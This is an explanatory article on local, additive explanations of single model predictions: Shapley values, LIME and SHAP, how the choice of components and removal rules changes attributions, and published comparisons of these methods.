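# Explaining single predictions by interpretable components

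## What it means to explain one prediction by its parts

A machine-learning model turns an input into an output, for example a film review into a sentiment score, a photograph into class probabilities, or a patient's record into a risk of disease. Its developers can usually say how accurate it is on average, but often not why it gave a particular output, because the calculation may involve millions of numbers that mean nothing to a reader. A local explanation addresses one such output. The explanations covered here divide the output among parts that a person can recognise (words, patches of an image, columns of a table, concepts) and give each part a number for how much it raised or lowered the result.

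*Why Should I Trust You?* (Ribeiro, Singh and Guestrin, 2016) illustrates the idea with a model that predicts flu. The explanation lists sneezing and headache as evidence for flu and the absence of fatigue as evidence against it, and a doctor can compare that list with what she already knows. *An Efficient Explanation of Individual Classifications using Game Theory* (Štrumbelj and Kononenko, 2010) uses a model of survival on the Titanic. With no information about a passenger, the chance of survival is 32%. For one adult woman travelling third class, the model predicts 67%. Her sex accounts for the whole rise, while her class and, slightly, her age lower the prediction. A breakdown like this can also expose a fault. If a patient ID number is among the main reasons for a diagnosis, the training data contains leaked information that will be useless in practice, a problem that would not be visible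 from an accuracy figure alone.

The breakdown describes only the model. It shows how the model used a passenger's sex, but not what caused anyone to survive. Sarpong and Commey (2026), in *Local Additive Feature Attribution*, distinguish attribution from causal analysis, which estimates what would happen if somebody intervened on a feature. The two give the same answer only under assumptions about how the data arose, and studies rarely state those assumptions.

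### Kinds of explanation

A local method explains one prediction, or the predictions for a small group of similar inputs. A global method describes the whole model's behaviour, for instance by ranking the columns of a table by how much the model's accuracy depends on them. The two can disagree and both be correct because, as Ribeiro and colleagues point out, a feature that is very important across a dataset may not affect a given prediction, and a feature that is unimportant overall may decide it. Carrillo, Cantú and Noriega (2021) note in *Individual Explanations in Machine Learning Models* that analysts can build on local explanations to explain groups of cases and then the whole model.

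Some models need no separate explanation, at least in principle. A reader can follow the branches of a small decision tree from the root to the leaf, or inspect the weights of a linear model. Researchers call such models intrinsically interpretable, and they call a method post hoc when it explains a model after training, whatever the model's form. Whether a model is intrinsically interpretable depends on its size as well as its type. Ribeiro and colleagues observe that even in a linear model, nobody can be expected to understand a prediction by inspecting the weights when hundreds or thousands of features contribute to it. Nearly all the methods in the following sections are post hoc.

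Methods also differ in what they need from the model. A model-agnostic method needs only outputs for inputs the analyst chooses, so it works on a neural network, a forest of decision trees or a commercial system behind an interface. A model-specific method uses the model's internals, such as the weights, the cut-offs in a tree, or the gradients, which measure how fast the output changes as each input number changes. Štrumbelj and Kononenko gave a practical reason to prefer model-agnostic methods. When an organisation replaces its model with a better one of another type, a model-specific explanation must be replaced too, and users must learn to read the new one. A model-agnostic method also lets an analyst compare two different models on the same case. Carrillo and colleagues point out that model-agnostic methods need many queries, which take time on a complex model, and that their explanations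 vary with the sample of inputs queried.

### Which number the explanation divides

An explanation by contributions divides a single number, but most models produce several. A classifier gives one score per class, so the analyst first picks a class, usually the predicted one. Štrumbelj and Kononenko could have explained the score for "did not survive" in the Titanic case instead. The choice of class changes the explanation. Ribeiro, Singh and Guestrin (2016), in *Local Interpretable Model-Agnostic Explanations (LIME)*, an introduction for general readers, explained an image classifier whose top three classes for one picture were "tree frog", "pool table" and "balloon". The frog's face supported "tree frog". Its hands and eyes, which look a little like billiard balls on green cloth, supported "pool table", and a red heart supported "balloon".

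The next choice is the scale of the number to be explained, which may be the probability *p* of the class or its log-odds, log(*p*/(1 − *p*)). The log-odds are zero when *p* = 1/2 and have no upper or lower limit. Many neural networks compute an unbounded score for each class, called the logit, before converting the scores into probabilities, and Sarpong and Commey explain that score. For a language model, which assigns a probability to each possible next token (a word or part of a word), the natural choice is the log-probability of a given answer, which is the sum of the log-probabilities of its tokens, each conditional on the text before it.

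Scale matters because contributions are supposed to add. A word that adds 1 to the log-odds raises a probability of 0.50 to 0.73, but it raises a probability of 0.98 only to 0.99. The word's effect is constant in log-odds, while its effect on the probability depends on the rest of the input. The Titanic model was easy to split into contributions because it was a Naive Bayes classifier, which multiplies one factor per feature, and taking the logarithm turns that product into a sum.

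Some methods explain the model's error instead of its output. In *Explaining by Removing*, Covert, Lundberg and Lee (2020) distinguish contributions to the output, which show what pushed the prediction up or down, from contributions to the loss, which show what made the prediction more or less correct and require the true label. Everything below concerns the output.

### Components, masks and the additive form

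A component is a part that a person can recognise and to which a method assigns a share of the prediction. Components can differ from the quantities the model uses. A text classifier may represent each word as a list of several hundred numbers, and an image classifier may take three colour values for every pixel, but the components in an explanation can still be words or patches of similar pixels.

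The interpretable representation of an input is the list of its components, each marked 1 for present or 0 for absent. In the original input, every component is marked 1. A mask is one pattern of ones and zeros, and with *M* components there are 2^*M* possible masks.

A mask has to be turned into a real input before the model can process it. Most models require a complete input. A credit model with a column for income, for example, will not run without an income. The analyst must therefore replace what is missing with something else, such as a grey patch, an average, or a value drawn from other people's records. The removal rule specifies the replacement. Given this rule, every set *S* of components has a value *v*(*S*), the model's output when only the components in *S* are present. The function *v* is called the value function, and it contains all the information about the prediction that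 a method of this kind can obtain.

A table of 2^*M* outputs is no explanation, though, and most methods compress it into one number per component. Lundberg and Lee (2017), in *A Unified Approach to Interpreting Model Predictions*, gave the standard form:

g(z) = φ₀ + Σ φᵢ·zᵢ

Here *z* is a mask in which *zᵢ* is 1 if component *i* is present and 0 if it is absent, and the sum runs over all components. The constant φ₀ stands for the output when no components are present. Each φᵢ (phi) is an attribution, the number the method assigns to component *i* as its contribution to this prediction. The component raised the output if φᵢ is positive and lowered it if φᵢ is negative.

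Lundberg and Lee use the term local accuracy for explanations in which φ₀ and all the attributions add up to the model's actual output for the original input. The property is attractive because the parts of an explanation should account for the whole prediction. Some methods guarantee it, while others only come close.

### The common recipe

Most model-agnostic methods reach their attributions by the same four steps.

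1. Split the input into components.
2. Mask: choose patterns of present and absent components, and build an input for each under the removal rule.
3. Query the model on those inputs and record the outputs.
4. Assign a number to each component from the recorded outputs.

Ribeiro and colleagues split the tree frog picture into patches and made copies with some of the patches turned grey. They recorded the probability the classifier gave to "tree frog" for each copy, then fitted a simple linear formula to the results. The patches with the highest positive weights formed the explanation.

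Covert and colleagues found the same mechanism in 26 published methods, although the inventors had described many of them in quite different terms. In their account, a method follows from three choices: how it removes features, which behaviour of the model it examines, and how it summarises the results. These choices can be combined freely, and the researchers built more than 60 new methods by recombining them. They also trace the reasoning to John Stuart Mill's method of difference, in which an investigator compares a case where a circumstance is present with an otherwise identical case where it is absent.

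### Three words and eight scores

Suppose a model scores the sentiment of short texts, positive for praise and negative for criticism, and gives the phrase "acting not good" a score of −2. The components are the three words. Masking a word means leaving it out. With three components there are eight masks, and the (invented) scores are these:

| acting | not | good | Words present | Score *v*(*S*) |
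|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0 | none | 0 |
| 1 | 0 | 0 | acting | 0 |
| 0 | 1 | 0 | not | −1 |
| 0 | 0 | 1 | good | 4 |
| 1 | 1 | 0 | acting, not | −1 |
| 1 | 0 | 1 | acting, good | 5 |
| 0 | 1 | 1 | not, good | −3 |
| 1 | 1 | 1 | acting, not, good | −2 |

How much did each word contribute to the −2?

The obvious approach is to remove each word in turn and measure how the score changes. The full text scores −2 and the empty text scores 0, so the amount to be explained is −2. Without "not" the score would be 5, so "not" contributed −2 − 5 = −7. Without "good" it would be −1, so "good" contributed −2 − (−1) = −1. Without "acting" it would be −3, so "acting" contributed −2 − (−3) = +1. The three contributions sum to −7 instead of the −2 to be explained.

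The result for "good" is also odd. The word scores 4 on its own, the highest of any single word, but here its result is slightly negative. This is because deleting "good" from the phrase raises the score a little, since "acting not" is less damning than "acting not good". The calculation correctly measures the effect of one deletion, but it does not divide the prediction among the words.

Adding each word separately to the empty text works no better. It gives "not" −1, "good" +4 and "acting" 0. These sum to +3, which has the wrong sign, while the first procedure overshoots the total.

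Both fail because "not" and "good" act together. Alone they score −1 and 4, which add up to 3, but the model gives the pair −3. The difference of −6 is an interaction, the part of an output that arises only when two or more components are present together. No choice of attributions can make the additive formula reproduce the whole table. To match the empty text and the single words, φ₀ must be 0 and the attributions must be −1, 4 and 0, but then the formula is off by 6 on "not good". Anyone building an additive explanation of this prediction therefore has to choose which rows of the table to match closely and how to allocate the −6 among the words.

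Removing one component at a time needs only one query per component plus the original prediction, whereas a full table doubles in length with every component added. Twenty words would require 1,048,576 scores, and Sarpong and Commey put the practical limit of exact calculation at about twenty components. Much of the work in later methods goes into estimating the full table's result from a small part of it.

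### Origins

In 1953, Lloyd Shapley introduced a way to divide a joint result fairly in cooperative games, where players form coalitions and each coalition can secure a certain payoff. His solution, the Shapley value, gives each player a single number, which Shapley (1967), in *The "Value of the Game" as a Tool in Theoretical Economics*, described as the player's "expected marginal worth to a coalition formed at random". Hart (2008), in *Shapley Value*, calls it a central solution concept of cooperative game theory. If the components are the players and the model's output is the payoff, a table like the one above describes a cooperative game.

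Machine-learning researchers took some time to make that substitution. In 2008 Marko Robnik-Šikonja and Igor Kononenko published a general method for explaining single predictions that perturbed one feature at a time and kept the rest constant. Two years later Štrumbelj and Kononenko explained what was wrong with it. The result of "1 OR 1" is 1. It is still 1 if the first value is hidden, so the first value seems irrelevant. The second seems irrelevant for the same reason, which leaves nothing to account for the result. If both values were hidden, and 0 and 1 were equally likely for each, the chance of a 1 would be three quarters. Knowing the values raises that chance by a quarter, but the one-at-a-time method attributes none of the increase to either value. The method fails here because it looks at too few combinations of inputs. It fails for the same reason on "acting not good", although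 there one word reverses another instead of duplicating it.

Their solution was to consider every subset of the features and use the Shapley value to divide the change in the prediction among the individual features. An earlier version of the method retrained the model for every subset. The 2010 version needed no retraining and used random sampling to avoid evaluating every subset.

LIME, which Ribeiro and colleagues presented in 2016, instead fits a local surrogate, a simple model that imitates the complex one on masked versions of a single input, and takes the attributions from the surrogate. In 2017 Lundberg and Lee combined the two approaches under the name SHAP. They showed that LIME and five other methods all use the additive form, and proved that the Shapley values are the only attributions in that form that satisfy local accuracy and two further conditions. The proof is sound, but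 it takes the value function as given. As Sarpong and Commey stress, the theorem does not specify what it means for a component to be absent, and two analysts who define absence differently will get different Shapley values from the same model.

Researchers compare and check explanation methods with measures such as rank correlation, surrogate fit, and deletion and insertion tests. Rank correlation measures how closely two explanations agree on the order of the components' importance, from 1 for identical orders through 0 for no relation to −1 for opposite orders. Sarpong and Commey cite work by Krishna and colleagues on six attribution methods and four tasks, in which the median rank correlation between explanations of the same prediction was below 0.5. Surrogate fit (R²) is the share of the variation in the model's outputs over masked inputs that the simple model reproduces. Deletion tests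 remove components from the input in order of attribution, insertion tests add them to an empty input in that order, and both record how fast the output changes.

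## Choosing the components

The three words of "acting not good" look like its natural components, but an analyst could also treat "not good" as one component. The table then has four rows, with scores of 0 for the empty text, 0 for "acting", −3 for "not good" and −2 for the whole phrase. The separate scores of the two components add up to −3, which is 1 away from the true total, while those of the three words added up to +3, which was 5 away. The gap is smaller because most of the interaction is now inside "not good". However, the table no longer shows that "good" scores 4 on its own, and no method that starts from these two components can recover that score, however often it queries the model.

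Sokol and Flach (2020), in *Towards Faithful and Meaningful Interpretable Representations*, argue that the interpretable representation defines the question an explanation answers. They observe that most researchers reuse one from earlier work without asking whether it suits their case. A representation may be unable to capture some of a model's behaviour. Ribeiro and colleagues give the example of a model that labels sepia-toned photographs "retro". The presence or absence of patches cannot explain this label, because the model responds to the tint of the whole picture. The representation would need a component for the tint, which the analyst could switch off by neutralising the colours.

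### Words and sentences

Words are the easiest components to work with. Readers know what they mean, and most text classifiers accept inputs of any length, so the analyst can actually remove a word. Each mask also corresponds to exactly one shortened text, as Sokol and Flach point out, so building the inputs from the masks involves no randomness.

When the components are words, an explanation shows which words pushed the score up or down, but not how their order affected it, because masking removes words without reordering the rest. LIME's usual representation for text, the bag of words, treats all occurrences of a word as one component, so masking "good" removes it everywhere in a review. Groups of neighbouring words, such as "not good", preserve some of the context that single words lose. For long documents, using whole sentences as components requires far fewer queries and leaves the remaining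 text readable, but shows only which sentences mattered.

### Image regions

A single pixel means nothing to a reader, so image explanations usually work with superpixels, which are patches of adjacent, similar pixels. Two standard algorithms, Quickshift and SLIC, group pixels by colour and position. The resulting explanation shows which parts of the image influenced the prediction, but not whether it was their colour, their texture or the object in them that mattered. A superpixel may also cut an object in half or join it to the background.

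Choosing the components deserves more attention than it gets. In *Segmentation and Smoothing Affect Explanation Quality*, Pihlgren and Främling (2024) varied the parts of a masking method one by one and scored the resulting explanations with a proxy for quality. Segmentation had a large effect on the scores, while the attribution formula, on which most papers concentrate, had little.

Newer work uses a large segmentation model to draw the regions. *Beyond Pixels* (Knab, Marton and Bartelt, 2024, revised 2025) uses Segment Anything, a model that outlines objects and their parts in almost any picture. The method discards regions below 500 pixels and arranges the rest in a tree, for example with a car above its doors and windshield. It assigns leftover pixels to the nearest region and runs LIME on the top level of the tree. If the user wants more detail, it splits the most important regions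 into their parts and runs LIME again. For video, SAM 2, the successor to Segment Anything, can follow a region from frame to frame, so one component can be a moving object.

Knab and colleagues report better scores than conventional segmentations on several measures, and closer agreement with concepts that people recognise. They concede that an explanation people find intuitive may not match how the model works. For example, a classifier may rely on a strip of texture running across a dog and the grass behind it, and not on the dog's outline. A segmentation that follows the outline will divide the strip between two components.

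### Table columns and bins

The columns of a table usually have meanings already, but it is hard to say when "age 50" counts as absent. A common solution, and LIME's default, is to divide each numerical column into ranges. The component is present if a value falls in the same range as the value for the person whose prediction is being explained, and absent otherwise.

Sokol and Flach show that this loses information in a way that can spoil the explanation. Suppose a risk model (the numbers are invented) gives 0.1 to people under 40, 0.5 to people from 40 to 60 and 0.9 to people over 60, and an analyst wants to explain the 0.5 for a 50-year-old. The component is "aged 40 to 60", which counts as absent for both younger and older people. In an unweighted linear fit with this one component, its attribution is the average output inside the range minus the average outside. If the sample contains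 as many younger people as older ones, the outside average is 0.5 and age receives an attribution of zero, although the model uses only age. The attribution is +0.2 if three quarters of the people outside the range are younger, and −0.2 if three quarters are older. Sokol and Flach derive the general result that the weights depend on how many sampled points fall in each cell, and that only the cut-offs around the explained person's own range matter.

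They recommend placing the cut-offs where the model's output changes, which a decision tree does automatically. In their tests on four datasets, which used the true labels in place of a model's predictions, trees produced more uniform cells than cuts at the quartiles. A tree needed 80 cells to do better than 441 quartile cells on house prices, and 224 to do better than 428 on a diabetes dataset. In the longer journal version, *Interpretable representations in explainable AI*, Sokol and Flach (2024) advise at most three ranges per column and suggest using the tree itself as the surrogate, since it can keep the younger and older groups apart.

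Many models store a category as several yes-or-no columns, one for each value. An explanation that treats each column separately can then count not smoking twice, once because "smoker = no" is true and once because "smoker = yes" is false. In *SHAP-based Explanations are Sensitive to Feature Representation*, Hwang, Bell and colleagues (2025) therefore add up the attributions of each category's columns.

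Hwang and colleagues' main finding is that the choice of ranges or categories can be used to manipulate how important a feature appears. For one person in a US income dataset, age was the most important feature, but it fell to fifth place when they grouped age into 12 equal ranges without changing the model. In some cases age fell or rose by as many as 20 places. Merging White and Asian people, or White and Black people, into one category could bring the importance of race close to zero. A lender that wanted to hide its use of age could search for ranges that make age appear less important, and the researchers built such a search.

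Patel (2026), in *When Feature Representation Changes Local Explanations*, found a milder effect. He trained a random forest on census data, froze it, and used LIME and KernelSHAP (a sampling method for estimating Shapley values) to explain 120 predictions with age divided into 3, 5 or 10 ranges. Changing the ranges moved KernelSHAP's attribution to age 2.4 to 59 times as much as rerunning the method with new random numbers did. With LIME, the change exceeded this noise in only two of six settings. The order of the features hardly changed for either method, with a median rank correlation of at least 0.979.

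These results conflict less than they seem to, because Hwang and colleagues stress the largest shifts and Patel reports medians. With three equal ranges, age's KernelSHAP rank changed by at least one place in 80% of Patel's cases. Patel also proves that, for KernelSHAP, putting age into ranges is the same as explaining the unchanged model for a person with a rounded age, compared with other people whose ages are also rounded. Both explanations are therefore calculated correctly, but they describe the model on different inputs. Anyone who reads the size of an attribution, and not just the order, needs to know which ranges the analyst used.

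### Segments of a time series

A heart trace or an accelerometer recording may contain thousands of measurements, so analysts group consecutive ones into segments. The explanation then shows which periods mattered to the prediction. It cannot show the effect of a rhythm or a slow trend that runs through the whole series, just as an explanation based on superpixels cannot show the effect of a sepia tint across a whole image.

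In *An Empirical Evaluation of Factors Affecting SHAP Explanation of Time Series Classification*, Papadeas, Serramazza and colleagues (2025) compared equal-length segments with those from seven algorithms that look for natural breaks in the signal, using five datasets and four classifiers. Equal-length segments did as well or better in most cases and required no computation. They conclude that the number of segments matters more than the method. Part of the reason is that the algorithms often produced nearly equal segments. The clearest exception was the dataset of light curves from stars, where some algorithms produced very uneven segments.

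Attributions need a correction when segments differ in length. If a segment of 10 points and a segment of 100 points each have an attribution of 2, giving every point the value 2 makes the long segment look ten times as important in total. Papadeas and colleagues divide each attribution by the segment's length, which gives 0.2 per point in the short segment and 0.02 in the long one, so the points in each segment add up to 2. This improved the scores of uneven segmentations in most of their tests.

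Recordings with several channels can be divided by both channel and time. *GroupSegment-SHAP* (2026) describes a method that groups variables which depend on each other, finds the break points of each group separately, and makes each combination of group and period a component. A component might be "pulse and blood pressure during the second minute". For other kinds of data, *Which LIME should I trust?* (Knab, Marton and colleagues, 2025), a survey of LIME's variants, lists components such as instruments in a music recording and nodes in a graph.

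### How many components

Finer components can locate the evidence more exactly, but they require more queries. A linear fit with *M* attributions and a constant needs at least *M* + 1 queries, and in practice many more, because each query removes many components at once. With 300 regions, each has a small effect that the analyst has to separate from the effects of some 150 others that are also missing, so repeated runs rank the regions differently. With 16 regions, the ranking settles quickly, but each region covers a sixteenth of the page and may contain a heading, a signature and a lot of blank paper.

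Small regions also make some replacements less effective, since a small patch of sky filled with its average colour still looks like sky.

### Nine ways to divide a scanned page

Telnoff, Boros and colleagues measured these effects in *When Superpixels Fail on Documents* (2026), using RVL-CDIP, a collection of 400,000 scanned documents in 16 categories. They trained ResNet-50, a widely used image-recognition network, on the 320,000 training pages. They then explained its predictions for invoices, budgets and forms, which look alike and often confuse the network. They kept LIME's other settings fixed, painted absent regions black, and used between 100 and 8,000 masks per page.

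Two of the nine segmentations were Quickshift and SLIC. A third used only the boxes that character-recognition software draws around pieces of text, and a fourth was a grid of four rows and four columns. The remaining five kept the text boxes whole and divided the rest of the page into a grid, from a single cell up to 30 × 10. The insertion and deletion scores summarise the class probability over each test, so a good explanation has a high insertion score and a low deletion score.

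| Segmentation | Rank correlation between runs | R² | Insertion | Deletion |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Quickshift | 0.432 | 0.389 | 0.080 | 0.073 |
| SLIC | 0.792 | 0.218 | 0.374 | 0.089 |
| Text boxes only | 0.933 | 0.557 | 0.764 | 0.031 |
| Plain 4 × 4 grid | 0.975 | 0.508 | 0.589 | 0.126 |
| Boxes and 1 × 1 grid | 0.875 | 0.571 | 0.179 | 0.359 |
| Boxes and 4 × 4 grid | 0.843 | 0.328 | 0.522 | 0.133 |
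| Boxes and 10 × 10 grid | 0.763 | 0.244 | 0.389 | 0.084 |
| Boxes and 20 × 10 grid | 0.688 | 0.266 | 0.304 | 0.086 |
| Boxes and 30 × 10 grid | 0.615 | 0.285 | 0.266 | 0.090 |

(For the plain grid's deletion score, the text of the paper has 0.389 where its table has 0.126.)

Telnoff and colleagues conclude that regions should follow the structure of the document, but their figures suggest that the number of regions matters at least as much for stability. The plain grid is drawn without regard to the text, yet it has the highest correlation between runs. The boxes with the finest grid follow the text and do worse than SLIC. Across individual pages, too, stability fell as the number of regions rose. The measure itself is biased towards small numbers of regions, because a page cut into hundreds of pieces has many blank ones with attributions near zero, and their order is random.

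The text boxes do better in the other columns, beating the plain grid clearly on insertion and deletion and slightly on R². But with the same boxes, turning the rest of the page into one additional component cuts insertion from 0.764 to 0.179. These scores evidently depend heavily on how the method treats the area between the boxes, and later sections return to the weaknesses of such tests. The missing experiment that would settle the matter is to run SLIC with as many regions as there are text boxes and see how much of the gap remains. This is feasible because SLIC lets the user set the approximate number of regions.

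The best argument for the boxes comes from a known fault in the data. Many RVL-CDIP pages carry identification codes that differ by category, and earlier work cited by Telnoff and colleagues found that networks rely on them in 25% to 50% of predictions. The codes are small, and SLIC tends to merge them with their surroundings. The researchers checked 60 pages by hand and found that LIME ranked the code first on 15 of them when it used text boxes. With SLIC, the code reached the top five on only 5 of those 15 pages. On the other 10 its average rank was about 39, so an analyst who looked at the highlighted superpixels would have missed the shortcut.

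The sample is small, and the comparison includes only pages where the boxes had already ranked the code first. Blacking out the code alone on those 15 pages would have shown directly how much the network depended on it. Still, the number of regions cannot explain this result. SLIC had dozens of regions on these pages, but none fitted the code.

### Comparing predictions and models

Some components recur across inputs, which lets an analyst combine local explanations. The word "good" can appear in thousands of reviews, and every row of a table has the same columns. Ribeiro and colleagues score each word's overall importance as the square root of the sum of its absolute attributions across documents, then use the scores to pick a few documents that together cover the important words. They also examined a classifier that separated messages about Christianity from messages about atheism with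 94% accuracy. One explanation highlighted "Posting", a word from the message headers. Because the component was a word, they could look it up in the training data. It occurred in 22% of the messages, and 99% of those were about atheism.

Superpixels do not recur from one photograph to the next, so averaging the attributions of, say, the twelfth patch in each would be meaningless. Ribeiro and colleagues suggest matching patches by features such as colour histograms but leave the idea to later work. For time series, *ShapeX* (2025) presents a method that learns short characteristic shapes during training and uses the stretches that match them as components, so the same shape can appear in many recordings.

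Ranges in a table fall between words, which can recur across texts, and superpixels, which are specific to one picture. Many analysts apply one set of cut-offs to every row, but Sokol and Flach compare this to laying the superpixels of one picture over another. Cut-offs that suit the model's behaviour for young applicants may be useless for old ones. Even a shared word can have different effects in different texts, since "good" raises the score of "acting good" and lowers that of "acting not good".

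Comparing two models on one input is easier. Superpixels come from the picture, so the analyst can explain both models with the same ones, though the comparison also requires the same removal rule. Two language models may split the same text into different tokens, so the analyst can use words or sentences as the components for both.

### A procedure for choosing

1. Write down the explanations that would matter if they were true, such as "it reads the code in the corner" or "it reacts to the tint". Check that some component, or small group of components, could express each of them.
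2. Start with units the reader knows: words or sentences, objects or text boxes, whole columns, equal stretches of time. Keep together what only makes sense together, like a negation and the word it negates, or the yes-or-no columns of one category.
3. Begin with few components and split the important ones. Split one or two unimportant ones as well, because a region can score zero when its parts pull strongly in opposite directions.
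4. Run the method several times with different random numbers. If the ranking changes, use more masks or fewer components. Patel recommends reporting this variation next to any claimed effect of the representation.
5. Compare the result with a plain grid, or equal segments, of about the same number. If the elaborate components do no better, their advantage is only that they are easier to read.
6. When the explanation may have consequences for somebody, fix the ranges and categories before computing it, and publish them with it. Then repeat the calculation with a second reasonable choice. An attribution for age that disappears when the ranges move by five years is weak evidence that the model ignores age.

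## Deciding what it means to remove a component

The eight scores for "acting not good" come from leaving words out, but images and tables need a replacement for whatever the analyst removes. The main removal rules are these:

| Removal rule | What replaces an absent component |
|---|---|
| Deletion | Nothing; the input becomes shorter |
| Fixed reference | A value chosen in advance, such as zero, grey, the column's average or a mask token |
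| Interventional | Values from other records, drawn without regard to the components that remain |
| Conditional | Values from records that match the components that remain |
| Generative filling | Content that a second model produces to fit the rest of the input |

Covert and colleagues consider a component removed only if its original value no longer affects the output. Some common removal rules don't meet this condition. A mountain in a photograph, for example, is still recognisable after blurring. LIME's default for tables replaces a value with one from a different range, so the replacement still depends on the original. LIME's default for images fills each region with its average colour, which also depends on the pixels it is meant to hide.

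The column average is a popular reference, but a model's output for the average input can differ greatly from its average output. Suppose a model gives a risk of 0.8 to people with very low or very high blood pressure and 0.1 to people in the middle. If half the patients are at each extreme, the average output is 0.8, but the output for the average blood pressure is 0.1. Covert and colleagues show that the average is a sound substitute when the columns are independent and the model is linear, but models that need explaining are seldom linear.

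### Three value functions

In the formulas below, *f* is the model, *x* is the input to be explained, *S* is the set of present components and *A* is the set of absent ones. The reference *r* contains fixed values, *X* is a record drawn at random from the data, and E denotes an average over such records.

Fixed reference: v(S) = f(x_S, r_A)

Interventional: v(S) = E[f(x_S, X_A)]

Conditional: v(S) = E[f(X) | X_S = x_S]

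The interventional formula keeps the person's own values for *S*, fills in the other features with values from randomly chosen people, and averages the model's outputs. The conditional formula averages only over people who share the person's values for *S*. Sarpong and Commey note that the two agree in general only when the features are independent.

A small example shows what happens otherwise. Suppose tax is a fixed share of income, and an analyst has rescaled both columns so that they have mean 0 and are always equal. The model outputs the income column and ignores tax. For a person with a 2 in both columns, the value functions are:

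| Columns present | Interventional | Conditional |
|---|---|---|
| none | 0 | 0 |
| income | 2 | 2 |
| tax | 0 | 2 |
| income and tax | 2 | 2 |

The two rules differ only when tax is present and income is absent. The interventional rule fills in the incomes of random people, which average 0. The conditional rule fills in only the incomes of people whose tax is 2, which are all 2.

The Shapley value averages a column's effect over all the orders in which the columns can be added. Under the interventional rule, income adds 2 whether it comes first or second and tax adds nothing, so the attributions are (2, 0). Under the conditional rule, whichever column comes first adds 2 and the other adds nothing, so the attributions average to (1, 1).

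A fixed reference of 0 in both columns also gives (2, 0). A reference of 1 gives (1, 0), because the person's output is only 1 above the reference's output.

### True to the model or true to the data

Lundberg and Lee proposed the conditional rule for SHAP in 2017 and used the interventional rule as an easier-to-compute approximation. In *Feature relevance quantification in explainable AI* (2019), Janzing, Minorics and Blöbaum argued that the interventional rule was the correct definition and warned other researchers against "improving" it.

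They distinguish a person's actual tax from the number in the tax field. The fields cause the output in the simple sense that changing a program's inputs can change its output. Here, changing the number in the tax field never changes the output, so an attribution of 1 for tax is false as a description of the program. The analyst doesn't need to know how income and tax are related in the world, because the explanation concerns only how the output depends on the fields.

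Chen, Janizek and colleagues (2020), in *True to the Model or True to the Data?*, show the same effect in health data. They trained a linear model on 25,535 people to predict death within five years from age, income, blood pressure and waist circumference. Body mass index was not an input, so its attribution was zero under the interventional rule. Under the conditional rule it received credit because it correlates with the inputs, and adding it to the list of features reduced the attributions of the others. A conditional explanation can therefore change when the analyst lists a feature that the model never receives.

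The case for the conditional rule starts from a second model, which outputs tax and ignores income. Both models give everyone in the data the same prediction. The interventional attributions change from (2, 0) to (0, 2), while the conditional ones remain (1, 1). Frye, de Mijolla and colleagues (2020), in *Shapley explainability on the data manifold*, argue that two models that agree on all realistic inputs should have the same explanation. The interventional attributions differ only because the models would give different predictions for people whose income and tax do not match, and there are no such people. A lender that replaced the income column with tax would still be using information about income, and the conditional attributions would show this.

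Covert and colleagues argue that if a model estimates the probability of an outcome, its outputs for partial inputs should also be probabilities, and should be consistent with one another under the laws of probability. They prove that, for a given distribution of the data, only the conditional rule guarantees this. Frye and colleagues checked a related prediction on a survey of drug use. They trained 1,024 random forests, one for every subset of ten yes-or-no answers, to predict whether a person had taken LSD. The average accuracy each answer added across these forests agreed with its conditional attribution, averaged over the data, in a single forest trained on all ten. The conditional rule therefore measures how informative an answer is, even if the same information was available to a particular model from other answers.

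Chen and colleagues conclude that the choice depends on the purpose. The interventional rule is "true to the model" and shows which input fields the program uses, while the conditional rule is "true to the data" and shows what we can learn about the prediction from knowing a field's value.

They support this with two experiments. In the first, they explained a model of loan default and replaced each applicant's values with the averages, one column at a time in order of attribution. The predicted risk fell much faster in the interventional order. But it was bound to, because in a linear model the interventional attribution of a column is its weight times the distance of its value from the mean, β(x − μ), which is exactly how much the output changes when the mean replaces the value. The test also changes one column while holding the others fixed, whereas a real applicant who earned more would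 also pay more tax.

The second experiment used gene measurements from leukaemia patients and a simulated drug response that depended on 40 of 1,000 genes. The researchers fitted a model that tends to select a few genes from each correlated group. Ranking genes by conditional attributions recovered more of the 40 than ranking them by interventional ones, as one would hope when the model is only a tool for learning about biology. However, interventional attributions gave a similar benefit when the researchers instead fitted a model that spreads its weights across correlated genes. Fitting that model took seconds, while estimating the quantities needed for conditional attributions took six hours.

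Not everyone accepts this division of labour. *Problems with Shapley-value-based explanations as feature importance measures* (2020) calls the disagreement the "indirect influence" debate and finds serious faults in both rules. The conditional rule requires a further model of how the features are related, and the interventional rule involves running the model on unfamiliar inputs. *Rational Shapley Values* (2021) distinguishes three rules and reserves "interventional" for one based on causes in the world, which suits questions about what would happen if a person's circumstances changed. This rule needs at least a partial causal ordering of the features, such as knowing that income affects tax and not the reverse.

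Another response is to report both effects. *Explaining the Model and Feature Dependencies by Decomposition of the Shapley Value* (2023) splits the Shapley value so that it explains both the model and the dependencies between features. Simple subtraction illustrates the idea in the tax example. Going from (2, 0) to (1, 1) moves one unit from income to tax, entirely because of the correlation.

The interventional rule is the better default for explaining why a model gave a particular output, and Chen and colleagues also recommend explanations true to the model for most uses. The conditional rule is better for finding out whether a model relies on information that several columns share. Every attribution should come with the rule used to compute it, because "tax: 1" and "tax: 0" are both correct in the example, depending on the rule.

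### Inputs unlike any the model has seen

The interventional rule can create inputs that describe impossible people, such as when it combines one person's age with another's family history to produce what *Rational Shapley Values* calls "teenage grandmothers". Training did not determine how the model should treat such inputs, so its outputs may be erratic. An explanation may therefore mislead, because a model can behave differently on masked inputs than on real ones.

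Frye and colleagues compared the interventional and conditional rules on generated data for which they knew the correct explanations. The data had 10,000 records of 20 numbers each. In 99% of the records, all 20 numbers were noisy copies of one hidden value, either 0 or 1. In the remaining 1%, the first five numbers clustered around the opposite value, which made the record an outlier. A detector identified the outliers with perfect accuracy, and a correct explanation had to give the five largest attributions to the first five numbers. Under the interventional rule, about a quarter of the explanations failed at the lowest noise level and two thirds at the highest. The conditional rule had a far lower error rate.

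The failures occur because the interventional rule can combine two normal records into one that resembles an outlier. If a record's numbers are all near 0 and the rule replaces some of them with numbers from a random record, half of the time the replacements will be near 1. A defender of the rule could object that Frye and colleagues defined the correct answer by how they generated the data, not by how the detector worked. But an explanation that leaves out a number responsible for the alarm would be of little use to anyone investigating it.

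The conditional rule avoids such mixtures only if the analyst can find or model suitable replacements. Looking up records that match on the remaining columns works for ten yes-or-no answers, but with many numerical columns there may be no match. Frye and colleagues propose training either a generative model that produces plausible values for whatever is missing, or a network that predicts the original model's output from partial inputs, which gives *v*(*S*) directly. They found the second method more accurate and stable but less flexible.

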